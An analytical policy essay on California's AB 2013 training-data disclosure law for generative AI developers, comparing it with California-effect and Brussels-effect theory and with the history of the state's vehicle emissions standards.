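# Can State Laws on Training-Data Disclosure Constrain Frontier AI Developers?

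## What California requires and what would count as a constraint

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) (AB 2013) requires developers of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, to publish a summary of their training data on their own websites. The requirement took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers that offer such systems to Californians. These include the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Whether one state's disclosure rule can change what these companies reveal or do depends on the rule's wording and on what counts as a change.

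### Training data and who wants to know about it

A generative model learns from examples such as books, web pages, pictures or songs. Software splits these into small units called tokens, the model predicts the next token in a sequence, and the training process slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers after each wrong prediction. OpenAI reportedly used about 13 trillion tokens for its 2023 model GPT-4, according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), a staff analysis of a later California bill on copyright. OpenAI declined to describe how it had built that dataset, citing competition and safety, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024).

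Members of the public have a stake because AI systems affect decisions about them. The California Labor Federation told the Judiciary Committee that AI could influence hiring and performance ratings while workers knew nothing about the data involved. Jacqui Irwin, the Assembly member who wrote AB 2013, became interested in the issue after hearing doctors discuss using AI to dispense medication. In KQED's *The Legislature’s Top Expert on Tech is Taking on the Industry*, she compared the problem to a clinical trial that tested a drug only on white suburban men.

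Copyright owners have a financial stake in disclosure, because an illustrator who does not know that a developer copied her drawings would have difficulty suing over them. By June 2026, developers faced more than 50 lawsuits over whether they may train on protected works without permission, and Anthropic was finalizing a $1.5 billion settlement over nearly 500,000 pirated works.

Regulators and researchers look for personal data, bias and illegal material in training data. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), reports that the Stanford Internet Observatory found 3,226 suspected entries of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a common image dataset. The researchers could search LAION-5B because it was public, but nobody outside a company can search its closed datasets in the same way.

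The industry's main objection to disclosure is that rivals want the information too. Developers spend heavily on choosing, mixing and cleaning data, and Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) likens the result to a secret recipe.

These audiences need different kinds of disclosure. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes written descriptions of a dataset from access to it, which can mean samples, the full data, or a yes-or-no answer about whether it contains a given item. A description is enough for someone who wants to know whether a model's data contains any personal information. The illustrator needs a yes-or-no answer about her own drawings, which AB 2013 does not give her. The paper calls this mismatch between goal and disclosure a specification gap. It also identifies an enforcement gap, where nobody makes firms comply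 or checks what they publish, and an impact gap, where accurate information changes nothing.

### What the law requires

Under the statute, a developer is any person, partnership, corporation, or state or local government agency that designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies an AI system for use by members of the public. A company's affiliates and a hospital's medical staff do not count as the public, so the law does not cover a tool made only for them.

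A developer must post the required documentation before making a generative system publicly available to Californians, whether free or paid. The same duty applies to any later version that materially changes the system's functions or performance. Such changes can come from retraining or from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller body of data. The law also covers systems released as far back as 1 January 2022, which needed documentation by the start of 2026. These include ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, and nearly every generative system that followed.

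AB 2013 binds anybody who offers the product in California, wherever the developer has its offices or computers. This makes it a market-access rule rather than a location-based one, which would cover only activity carried out in a particular place and which a firm could escape by moving that activity.

The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets, covering twelve topics:

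1. their sources or owners
2. how they serve the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, for which general ranges will do
4. the types of data points: the kinds of label, or the general characteristics of unlabelled data
5. whether copyright, trademark or patent covers any of the data, or all of it is in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they contain personal information
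8. whether they contain aggregate consumer information, meaning data about groups of consumers without their identities
9. whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and for what purpose
10. the period of collection, and whether collection continues
11. the dates of first use in development
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, which software generates to resemble a real sample

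Half of these are yes-or-no questions, and a developer can answer most of them with just a yes. The law counts testing and validation as training, so the disclosure duty also covers data that never shaped the finished model.

The law exempts three kinds of systems: those whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, those whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in the national airspace, and those developed for national security, military or defense purposes and available only to a federal entity. None of these exemptions covers a general-purpose chatbot.

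The law has no size threshold. On Goodwin's reading, it seems to extend beyond the frontier developers to any company that materially modifies someone else's model and offers the result to the public. A legislative analysis reproduced in CalMatters' public record of the bill, *AB 2013* (2024), raises some doubt about this by describing the duty as limited to a system's original developer. That description is hard to reconcile with a definition that still includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a system.

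The law also has no exception for trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because rivals do not know it and that its owner takes care to protect. Pillsbury's *California Legislature Passes Generative AI Training Data Transparency Bill* points out that the law also contains nothing that overrides California's existing trade-secret protection. Developers therefore have to guess which law prevails when the two conflict.

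California's training-data disclosure law has no penalty clause and assigns no agency to enforce it. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected enforcement to run through the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute on business practices. Shen and colleagues note that civil penalties under that statute reach $2,500 per violation.

AB 2013 does not define its most important phrase, "high-level summary." Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) finds it unclear whether a developer could comply by stating only that it used large amounts of text and images from the internet. The summary must cover the listed topics without being "limited to" them, but the developer decides almost entirely how much detail to give on each.

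### How the bill lost its detail

Irwin, a former engineer whom the lobbying group TechNet had named its legislator of the year in 2017, was an unlikely opponent for the technology industry. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), as she introduced it on 31 January 2024, covered every kind of AI and required "a description of each dataset" on six topics. In April she raised the number of topics to twelve, where it stayed, but later versions of the bill required less detail.

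| | Bill in April 2024 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All AI | Generative AI released since January 2022 |
| Basic duty | A description of each dataset | A high-level summary of the datasets |
| Number of data points | A figure, with estimates for changing datasets | General ranges suffice |
| Categories of data | A clear definition of each, with format and sample values | A description of the types |
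| Cleaning and processing | A description | Whether it happened, and why |
| Merged datasets | Disclosure for each original dataset | Nothing |
| Dates of use | First and last | First only |

Staff of the Assembly committee that later approved the bill 8 to 1 proposed the change to a "high-level summary" at the first hearing. They reasoned that each required fact might be harmless alone, but that a competitor might combine them to infer exactly what data a company had used. The word "high-level" has drawn most of the later attention, but the switch from "each dataset" to "the datasets" probably weakened the disclosure requirement as much, because it lets a developer describe all its data together.

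The Senate made most of the other cuts, though not every change favored the industry. Under the June version, the developer of a pre-2025 system could rely on "reasonably available" information and, if it found none, describe how it had searched. The August amendments replaced that option with the 2022 cut-off.

In April, an industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had asked for narrower definitions of "training" and "developer", a bill limited to high-risk AI, an exemption for systems already in use, and an express bar on private lawsuits. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) joined the opposition and warned of consumer fatigue. The Chamber also argued that the choice of data is proprietary, and it doubted that a list of data would tell a buyer how well a model performs at a given task. The doubt about performance is fair. Shen and colleagues reach a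 similar view about bias, since a developer can correct for a skewed dataset during training, and a representative dataset does not guarantee an unbiased model.

The bill's supporters included the Labor Federation, the Concept Art Association, privacy groups such as Oakland Privacy, and the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group for AI disclosure. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, joined a letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it (Transparency Coalition, 2024). The Transparency Coalition's *California's Training Data Transparency Act moves to Senate floor* quotes a supporter who responded to the trade-secret argument by asking why companies announce every licensing deal if the data is so secret. That answers the argument only in part, because an announcement reveals one supplier but not the proportions of the data mix or how the data was cleaned. Oakland Privacy warned that the bill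 would need to prescribe a format if ordinary people were to use the disclosures, but the legislature did not prescribe one.

CalMatters' record suggests that the amendments reduced opposition to the bill. In late June eleven organizations opposed it, including groups representing insurers, bankers and land-title companies, which use predictive software but had little to do with chatbots. By 20 August, the day after the Senate confined the bill to generative AI, a floor analysis listed three opponents. The Assembly had passed the bill 56 to 8 in May. No senator voted against it in August, and the Assembly accepted the Senate's changes 75 to 0.

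### Four tests of a constraint

A developer can comply fully with AB 2013 without changing how it operates. Showing that the law is a constraint therefore takes more than pointing to a page on a company's website, and it involves four separate questions.

**Does the law produce information that was not already public?** The baseline is everything a diligent outsider could already find in research papers, court files, licensing announcements and documents that companies publish for other governments. Those government documents are important because the EU AI Act requires a public summary of training content, on a fixed template, for each general-purpose model. A named source, a date or a quantity that nobody outside the company knew would count as new information, even if few people read it, but a statement that the company uses "publicly available data" would not.

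**Does it change how developers gather or use data?** A company might license books instead of scraping them, drop a source, or stop training on its users' conversations. It would be hard to show that the law caused such a change. If a developer buys more licenses in 2026, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement would explain it at least as well as the disclosure requirement. Some changes would also be hard for outsiders to see. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff cited research finding that many companies do not document their training data even internally, for fear of what they would find. A law that made such a company inventory its data would change its conduct even if the published summary were useless.

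**Does its effect reach beyond California?** It does in a trivial sense, because anyone in the world can read the web page. A stricter test is whether it changes behavior outside the state. Developers might apply a practice adopted for California to all their users, or other governments might copy the rule.

**Can it survive courts and Congress?** US states may legislate on most subjects, but their laws must comply with the federal Constitution, including the First Amendment's protection of speech. Valid federal law can also displace state law, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, as it did when it made the Copyright Act the exclusive source of rights equivalent to copyright, and courts can also find preemption where state and federal law conflict. xAI has already sued to block AB 2013 on constitutional grounds. Unlike the other three tests, this one concerns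 whether the law lasts rather than what it does, so a law could pass it without having any effect, or have real effects before being struck down or preempted.

Passing one test is little evidence that a law will pass the others. A law may reveal new information without changing any developer's conduct, and a vague rule may still be vague after twenty states adopt it.

### What a firm can do in response

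The most obvious response is for a firm to give all users what California requires. It could also comply only in California. This makes little sense for a disclosure on a website, since one Californian reader could copy the page for the rest of the world. It is a realistic option if a rule affects the product itself, because the firm can build a separate version for the state.

Vague compliance is cheaper than either. The developer posts a document that covers all twelve topics but commits to almost nothing on any of them. The wording of AB 2013 encourages this. Goodwin observed in January 2026 that the first summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic identified no specific datasets. Outsiders can find it difficult to tell a vague summary from an honest attempt to meet a vague standard.

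Developers can also respond by withdrawing or relocating. Withdrawal means no longer offering a product or feature in the state, usually by blocking users there. It ends the duty for future releases, but the developer loses its Californian customers. Relocation means moving offices, staff or computing out of the state. It does not end the duty under AB 2013 as long as Californians can still use the system. Relocation matters for other state rules, such as taxes or limits on data centers, and a threat to relocate can still influence legislators who care about jobs.

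The remaining responses challenge the law itself. A firm can sue, arguing for instance that the law takes its trade secrets or compels it to speak. It can also lobby Congress to preempt the law. If Congress agreed, the obligation would end for every developer, and similar laws in other states could fall too. A company can combine these responses, for example by posting a vague summary while supporting a lawsuit and lobbying Congress.

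## Theory: when one state's rule spreads and when firms avoid it

When one jurisdiction regulates more strictly than its neighbors, firms may follow the strict rule in other markets too, or they may move away and pressure the jurisdiction to relax it. Scholars have developed theories of both outcomes, which conflict less than they seem to because they mostly concern different kinds of rules.

### The California effect and the Brussels effect

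David Vogel, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the California effect in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. A firm that wants to sell in a large, strict market has to meet that market's standards. Once it has redesigned its product, it may find that selling one version everywhere is cheaper than making two. This gives it a reason to want other governments to adopt the strict rule, since rivals that never sold into the strict market would then have to meet it too. Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, call the resulting alliance of environmentalists and regulated firms "Baptists and bootleggers", after the preachers and smugglers who both gained from bans on alcohol.

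Their review of the research finds the effect most likely when a rule governs the product itself, when the strict market is relatively large and clearly stricter than others, and when compliance costs little compared with the value of market access. Two trade disputes illustrate the importance of cost. The European Community's ban on fur from leg-hold traps led Canada and, to a lesser degree, the United States to tighten their trapping policies, a change that was fairly cheap. The Community's ban on hormone-treated beef closed an important export market to American farmers, but the US kept its rules because changing them would have cost much more.

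The requirement that a rule govern the product excludes much regulation. Steel from a dirty furnace is identical to steel from a clean one, so a steelmaker has no commercial reason to adopt another country's emission limits. Vogel and Kagan report that inside the EU, product standards rose toward those of the greener members, while standards for production processes often settled near those of the least strict members.

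Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, applied the idea to the EU, whose rules on chemicals, food and privacy shape business far outside Europe. A shorter version, *Exporting Standards* (2014), sets out five conditions that a jurisdiction must meet to do this through markets alone:

1. a market so large that firms cannot afford to give it up
2. regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write rules and the power to punish firms that break them
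3. a preference for strict rules, because a firm that meets the strictest standard has usually met the others
4. inelastic targets, meaning that the rule applies to something that cannot easily leave, such as a consumer market, rather than to capital
5. non-divisibility, meaning that a firm cannot keep different standards in different markets, or would lose money by doing so

The first four conditions only give a jurisdiction power over firms that sell there. The rule spreads further only if the fifth, non-divisibility, also holds. Non-divisibility can be legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, the deal could not go ahead anywhere, although American authorities had cleared it, because two companies cannot merge in one place and stay separate in another. Non-divisibility can also be technical, as when Google struggled to isolate its European data. Most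 often it is economic. Dow Chemical, for example, brought its whole output into line with the EU's chemicals law because separate production would have cost too much.

Firms can easily vary other products and practices by market. Film distributors put region codes on DVDs, and a multinational employer can give long vacations in Europe and short ones elsewhere. Bradford also warns that technical barriers to this kind of separation may not last, because a strict rule gives firms a reason to invent ways around them.

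### The race to the bottom

The opposite theory began with American company law. A company can incorporate in any state and do business in all of them, so states competed for incorporation fees by relaxing their rules. Delaware won with the rules that managers liked best, and scholars named the pattern the Delaware effect.

The race-to-the-bottom argument extends this to pollution and other harms. To gain jobs and tax revenue, states compete for mobile firms by offering weak standards. In *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (1996), Swire describes the feared result as standards below the level that would be best for the states' own residents. This can happen even if every state would prefer that they all keep strict standards, because a state that does so alone loses factories to other states. Supporters therefore favor a federal minimum that no state can undercut.

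Revesz (1997), in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*, disputes this. A state that competes for industry is selling a good, the right to locate there, and competition between sellers usually benefits society. He relies on a model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, in which many jurisdictions each choose a tax on capital and an environmental standard. More capital raises residents' wages, but attracting it means giving up some tax revenue or clean air. Competition pushes the tax down until it just covers the public services that the capital uses, such as fire protection. Each jurisdiction then tightens its environmental standard until

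residents' willingness to pay for one more unit of environmental quality = the wages they would lose by having it.

That is also the best standard for society as a whole, so in this model the race does no damage.

The result depends on the assumptions. If states tax capital above the cost of services, the model predicts standards that are too lax, because a state then loses tax revenue as well as wages when a factory leaves. Daniel Esty, one of the critics Revesz was answering, argued that such taxes are pervasive and that states act strategically, unlike the small sellers in a competitive market. Revesz replies that the evidence on taxes is mixed and that strategic behavior can make standards too strict when a state has market power as easily as it can make them too lax when a firm does. He adds that under a federal minimum for pollution, states could still compete by, for example, weakening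 other regulations or cutting public services.

The dispute over whether competition between states harms their residents does not settle whether a single state can bind a large company. Both sides assume that the company can escape a rule by moving, which is false for many rules.

### Which rules a firm can escape by moving

A firm can escape a location-based rule, such as a limit on factory emissions, by moving the factory. Leakage, in which the regulated activity rises elsewhere and cancels part of a local rule's effect, is mainly a problem for location-based rules. AB 2013 is a market-access rule, so a developer that moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Texas would still have to comply. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) describes California's AI laws in general as binding a company in London or Tokyo that serves Californians.

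Commentary on California's power sometimes blurs the distinction between having offices in the state and selling there. Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that SB 53, the state's frontier-model safety law, effectively sets a national standard because most major AI companies operate in California. If "operate" means having offices there, this is the wrong explanation for a market-access rule, which applies to companies that sell in the state wherever they are based.

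Having offices in a state also makes a company easier to take to court there and gives it jobs to bargain with. According to an earlier Brookings article, 32 of Forbes' top 50 AI companies were in California. That concentration gives the industry considerable influence over the state's legislators. Vogel and Kagan describe a "political drag effect", in which governments avoid strict rules because they fear losing business, even when the fear is unfounded. A threat to relocate can therefore weaken even a market-access bill before it passes.

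AB 2013 also combines features of product and process rules. Rules about production processes, such as training, usually don't spread well. But California attaches its disclosure duty to the product's release, much as the European fur ban used market access to influence how trappers in other countries caught animals. This gives the state some leverage over information about training in data centers it does not control.

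### A firm's choice in numbers

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) breaks a firm's response to a strict rule into two decisions. The firm first decides whether to stay in the market and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or keep a second version for other places. It will sell one version if the compliant product would earn more outside the strict market than a non-compliant one would after subtracting the extra cost of maintaining two versions. The fixed cost of compliance does not affect the second decision, because a firm that stays has to pay it either way.

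A stripped-down version of their comparison needs five quantities:

- P, the firm's yearly profit before the rule
- s, the share of that profit that comes from the strict state
- F, the fixed cost of complying
- c, the fraction of profit that the firm loses wherever it sells the compliant version
- D, the cost of maintaining a second version

The firm's profit under each response is then:

- uniform compliance: (1 − c)P − F
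- split product: (1 − cs)P − F − D
- withdrawal: (1 − s)P

Uniform compliance is more profitable than a split product when **c(1 − s)P < D**, meaning the profit lost by selling the compliant version outside the state is smaller than the cost of a second version. Uniform compliance is more profitable than withdrawal when **cP + F < sP**, and a split product is more profitable than withdrawal when **csP + F + D < sP**.

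Suppose a firm earns $1,000 million a year and complying costs a fixed $10 million. These and the other figures below are invented, though the 12% share in most rows is roughly California's share of the US population.

| Situation | Uniform | Split | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 12%, c = 2%, D = $30m | **$970m** | $957.6m | $880m |
| Second version is cheaper (D = $10m) | $970m | **$977.6m** | $880m |
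| State is small (s = 1%) | $970m | $959.8m | **$990m** |
| Rule is burdensome (c = 15%) | $840m | **$942m** | $880m |

In the first row, the firm applies the state's rule everywhere. If a second version of the product is cheaper to make, the firm applies the rule only in that state, and if the state accounts for only 1% of the profit, the firm leaves. In the last row, the firm would rather leave than apply the rule to all its customers, but it stays because it can sell a separate version in the state.

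For AI, the cost of a second version depends on which part of the system must change. Siegmann and Anderljung expect it to be high when compliance requires changing a system's foundations. A rule that banned certain training data could force a developer to train a second model, whereas the developer could show a required warning at the start of a chat only to users in one state.

### When the rule requires disclosure

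Applying this comparison to AB 2013 takes some further steps, which are original reasoning rather than findings from the literature.

A disclosure rule does not make the product worse. The main cost is the loss of secrecy, since rivals can use what they learn. Call this loss L. It falls on the firm's whole business, because competitors anywhere can read the page, so the split option disappears. The firm discloses fully only if that is better than leaving:

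**F + L < sP**

Suppose preparing the documentation costs $1 million. With 12% of its $1 billion profit at stake in the state, the firm would accept a secrecy loss of up to $119 million. In practice, preparation could cost more than $1 million. Perkins Coie, a law firm, notes that developers may have to compile records after the fact for models whose training data accumulated over time.

L includes only what is still secret, so repeating for California what a developer has already published in Europe costs almost nothing.

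Siegmann and Anderljung expect disclosure requirements in the EU's rules for online platforms to influence firms worldwide unless the information would be especially damaging to release. If Google had to publish its full search model, for example, websites could game the rankings, so Google might run a separate algorithm for Europe. An AI developer cannot confine the page to California, but it could return to the split option by offering Californians a different model, trained on data it does not mind describing. That would mean paying for another training run or giving Californians an older product, so it makes sense only when the secret is very valuable.

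Vague compliance avoids most of the secrecy loss but carries some risk of a penalty. If q is the probability of a fine and X is its size, vagueness pays better than full disclosure when

**qX < L**

With a 10% chance of a $1 million fine, the expected penalty is $100,000. If the secrecy is worth $50 million, the firm keeps $998.9 million by being vague and $949 million by disclosing fully. At those odds, the fine would have to exceed $500 million to make full disclosure the better choice. If a court also ordered a firm that lost to publish the missing details, the fine would still have to exceed $450 million, because the firm would have a 90% chance of keeping its secret.

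The wording of a law also affects q, which depends on whether someone brings a case and whether the court then finds the page inadequate. If the chance of a case is 20% and the chance that the firm loses it is 50%, q is 10%. An undefined phrase such as "high-level summary" makes the firm less likely to lose, however diligent the enforcer is.

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates regulated firms that choose among seven strategies, from exceeding the rules to openly breaking them. The firms weigh profit against compliance costs, expected penalties, adjustment costs and damage to their reputation. They save money by moving toward the limit of what the rules allow, and some of the cheaper options are legal. The simulation uses assumed numbers rather than estimates from a real industry, so it cannot show how common such behavior is.

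It does suggest adding reputation to the inequality. If customers punish evasive companies, a vague disclosure is worthwhile only when the expected fine plus the lost goodwill is less than L. This could matter for a developer that sells to hospitals or banks, though less so if every competitor's disclosure were equally vague, since customers would have no better alternative.

### The five conditions applied to AB 2013

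Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) predicts that AI companies will probably treat the state's rules as a de facto national standard. The five conditions only partly support that prediction for AB 2013.

The Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, put California's economy at over $3 trillion, which would make it the fifth largest in the world. It also described the state's ingredient-disclosure law for cleaning products as the de facto national standard. That is an encouraging precedent for a state disclosure rule, though a policy magazine's description is weaker evidence than a count of the product labels that changed.

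California's market may still be too small to keep developers from withdrawing. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that AI companies might leave the United Kingdom rather than meet new requirements, and the British economy is about as big as California's. For a developer with customers around the world, California's share of profit could also be far below 12%. The state produces roughly 4% of world output, while estimates that Siegmann and Anderljung collected in 2022 put the EU's share of the AI market at 15% to 22%. With a 4% share, the firm in the example would withdraw if full disclosure cost it more than $39 million in lost secrecy. The true share is probably higher than 4%, because many technology companies in the state buy AI services. Withdrawal could also cost a developer more than its California profit, because national employers with staff in the state may not want a tool that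 some of their employees cannot use.

AB 2013 is weakest on regulatory capacity because it designates no enforcer and sets no penalty of its own. Bradford treats the power to impose sanctions as an important part of capacity. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that without enforcement, firms may not comply even inside the jurisdiction, which leaves no compliant behavior to spread.

California's law is strict about who must disclose but lenient about how much. The EU's fixed template leaves developers less discretion, so it is more likely to set the worldwide level of disclosure where the two overlap. California's law could still add to disclosure on topics where its list goes further. Bradford observes that firms unable to separate their markets sometimes meet a combination of the strictest requirements from several places.

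AB 2013 largely meets the condition of inelastic targets, because its duty applies to developers that serve Californian users, and those users will not leave the state to use a chatbot. Some might use software that disguises their location, so a developer that blocked California could still keep part of its business there.

Non-divisibility is harder to judge. The page itself is indivisible, but an online model is not, because a developer can block users in one state far more easily than a carmaker can redesign an engine. Blocking is still a form of withdrawal, however. The company cannot keep its Californian revenue while withholding the information, so it still has to compare L with what it earns in the state. The ability to block by state matters more if the developer blocks only its newest model and continues to sell older ones. It then gives up a small part of its Californian profit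 to protect its most valuable secrets, so a much smaller L makes blocking worthwhile.

Vague compliance also weakens the political half of the California effect. A developer that had disclosed its data sources in detail would have good reason to lobby other states and Congress to require the same of its rivals, and it would have shown that a company can survive such disclosure. But a developer has little reason to want other governments to copy the rule if it lost almost nothing by posting a few general paragraphs.

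## Case histories: vehicle emissions standards

The California effect is named after the state's rules on car exhaust, the longest-running case of one state influencing what a national industry sells. At different times, these rules spread because the state's market was large, because other states copied them, because the federal government adopted them, or because technology developed for California worked just as well elsewhere. But California has needed federal permission to set them since 1967.

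### The waiver and the states that copied California

California began statewide work on car pollution in 1957 and wrote the country's first vehicle emissions standards in the 1960s. By 1967 several other states were preparing to follow. Carmakers asked Congress for a single national standard, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). They argued that differing state rules would be a serious economic strain because of how they manufactured cars.

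Congress agreed and barred states from setting emission standards for new cars, but California's delegation won an exception. The federal government had to waive the ban for any state that had adopted its own exhaust standards before 30 March 1966, and only California had. This is now section 209 of the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must grant a waiver unless it makes one of three findings:

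- California was arbitrary in judging its standards, taken together, to be at least as protective as the federal ones.
- The state does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions".
- The standards are inconsistent with the Act's own requirements for vehicle rules, which take account of feasibility, cost and lead time.

The Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025) counts more than 100 California waiver requests since 1967. EPA had refused one request, in 2008, and withdrawn one waiver, in 2019.

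In 1977, when many other states were missing federal air-quality deadlines, Congress passed section 177, which let states adopt California's car standards if they copied them exactly and gave carmakers two years' notice. In 1990 Congress also barred states from forcing carmakers to build a "third vehicle", different from both the federal and the California car. A state that wanted stricter rules than the federal ones could therefore only adopt California's.

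By 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, estimates that these states and California together account for 39.7% of new car registrations and 25.4% of new heavy vehicles. Any single standard covers at most these shares, since many states adopted only some of them.

### Separate California cars

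For years carmakers built a different version of their cars for California. *Before the Muskie Act*, Ate Up With Motor's history of early emissions law, describes a pump that Ford developed for its 1966 California cars. The pump blew fresh air into the exhaust ports to burn off carbon monoxide and unburned fuel. A carmaker could add a part like this to some cars and leave it off others.

The early standards spread mainly because the federal government adopted them. In her 2026 ruling in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Beryl Howell quotes an appeals court's finding that the first federal standards were "largely borrowed from California". The same thing happened with on-board diagnostics, the computers that detect faults in a car's emission controls. California required them in 1988, two years before Congress required them nationwide.

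It is harder to judge how much credit California deserves for the catalytic converter, which turns exhaust gases into less harmful ones. CARB's *Pollution standards authorized by the California waiver* states that carmakers developed it in response to state regulations and that it first became compulsory on 1975 models. But CARB is describing its own achievements, and Congress had set tough national limits in 1970, so carmakers were designing for both sets of rules. The converter's need for unleaded fuel also helped it spread. Leaded gasoline ruins a converter, so drivers needed unleaded fuel wherever they went, and the fuel supply had to change outside California too.

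Carmakers sold separate versions for California and the rest of the country for a long time. When Congress banned a third version in 1990, the committee responsible still wrote of a California car and a "49-state" car. California was the largest state market throughout, but that alone had not persuaded carmakers to sell one version everywhere.

As other states copied California's standards, carmakers had less reason to build a separate version for the rest of the country. By 2019 the states that followed California made up about a third of the US car market, and the Stanford publication & the West reported that makers no longer designed for different standards. The hypothetical firm from the theory section shows why the share matters. If compliance costs 2% of profit, selling the strict version outside the strict states costs the firm $17.6 million when those states provide 12% of its profit,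 but $12.1 million when they provide 39.7%. A second version that costs $15 million to maintain would save money in the first case but not in the second.

Market share was one reason, but automakers also promised to sell cleaner cars nationwide in a bargain over a different California rule, the zero-emission mandate.

### The zero-emission mandate and its retreats

In 1990 CARB adopted a low-emission vehicle program with two very different parts. One set a limit on smog-forming organic gases, averaged over all the cars a maker sold in the state. For ordinary cars the limit fell from 0.25 grams per mile in 1994 to 0.062 in 2003, a cut of about 75%. Makers could mix cleaner and dirtier models, save credits for later or sell them to competitors. They protested that they could not meet the standards in the time allowed, but they did better than expected. In 1996 the Honda Civic became the first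 car to meet the low-emission standard, according to a CARB timeline (2026).

The other part was a sales quota, which required zero-emission vehicles to make up 2% of each large maker's California sales in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. Only battery cars qualified at the time. In 1990 CARB expected that an electric car in 2000 would cost $1,350 more than a conventional one, because of its batteries. CARB reduced the quota as its estimate of the extra cost rose to between $5,000 and $10,000 by 1994 and about $20,000 by 2000.

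| Year | What CARB changed | Background |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002 | Experts expected advanced batteries in 2000 or 2001 at the earliest |
| 1998 | Let large makers meet up to 60% of the quota with near-zero-emission cars | Makers had been asking for partial credits since 1994 |
| 2001 | Let them meet another 20% with advanced cars such as hybrids | A second panel put batteries at $9,500 to $13,000 each, for a range of 70 to 100 miles |
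| 2003 | Offered an alternative based on about 250 fuel-cell cars across the industry by 2008, and moved the start to 2005 | A federal judge had blocked the mandate in a suit by makers and dealers |

The National Research Council called the original mandate a misjudgment that had damaged CARB's credibility. General Motors alone spent an estimated $1 billion on zero-emission cars.

Yet the first rollback of the mandate did more for drivers outside California than the mandate itself. When CARB dropped the early quotas in 1996, it signed agreements with the seven makers concerned. They promised to put more than 1,800 advanced-battery electric cars on California's roads as a demonstration, and to make up for the lost emission cuts by selling low-emission gasoline cars nationwide several years before federal law could have required it. Other states got cleaner cars without asking for them because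 California traded away part of a rule that the makers badly wanted to escape.

The longer-term benefits are less certain. One of CARB's own expert panels found that research prompted by the mandate had improved the batteries in hybrids. The Council made its judgment in 2006, when battery cars looked commercially hopeless. Electric cars later succeeded, but so much other battery research took place in the following years that their success is weak evidence that the 1990 quota helped.

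The sales quota also caused a problem when other states copied it, because each additional state required makers to supply more cars. In 2003, CARB addressed this problem by letting a fuel-cell car placed in any participating state count toward California's quota. Copying an exhaust limit adds little to a maker's design costs, since the compliant car already exists. A disclosure law is closer to the exhaust limit in this respect, since one document can satisfy any number of states if their requirements are the same.

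### The greenhouse-gas law and the national deal

In 2002, California passed the first state law requiring cuts in greenhouse gases from new cars. CARB wrote the standards in 2004, to start with the 2009 model year, and applied for a waiver in 2005. EPA refused the waiver in 2008, reasoning that greenhouse gases spread evenly around the globe, so California had no special local conditions that called for its own standards.

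The Obama administration reversed the decision in 2009. EPA now asked whether California needed its vehicle program as a whole, and it clearly did because of the state's smog. The administration then negotiated a national program with California and the carmakers. California agreed to accept cars that met the federal greenhouse-gas standards, the carmakers dropped their lawsuit, and EPA granted a further waiver in 2013. Carmakers could now build one fleet that satisfied California, EPA and the federal fuel-economy regulator, under standards covering model years 2012 to 2025.

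California's standard spread mainly because the federal government adopted it, although the states that copied California gave automakers a strong reason to negotiate. How much more California contributed is hard to say. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that EPA could regulate greenhouse gases from cars, and an administration that wanted to do so might have acted without pressure from any state. California had at least written a standard and got automakers to negotiate.

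### The makers that signed in 2019

The first Trump administration set out to undo this arrangement. *Proposed California Waiver Withdrawal*, a fact sheet from NHTSA, the fuel-economy regulator, gives EPA's main argument that California did not need its own greenhouse-gas and zero-emission rules to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions. NHTSA itself argued that carbon dioxide limits relate to fuel economy, which a 1975 law reserves for the federal government. In September 2019, EPA withdrew the relevant parts of the 2013 waiver.

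Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen nevertheless made agreements with California to keep cutting emissions. Howell, drawing on a 2024 appeals court decision, writes that they did so because they had already invested in updating their fleets and demand for electric cars was growing. EPA restored the waiver in 2022.

This is probably the best evidence that a state standard can influence companies after it loses legal force. Five large companies kept to rules that the federal government had just declared unenforceable. But of their two reasons, only the investment is clearly due in part to California's rules, since customers might have wanted electric cars anyway. The companies may also have expected a later administration to restore the waiver, in which case signing was an easy way to prepare for that.

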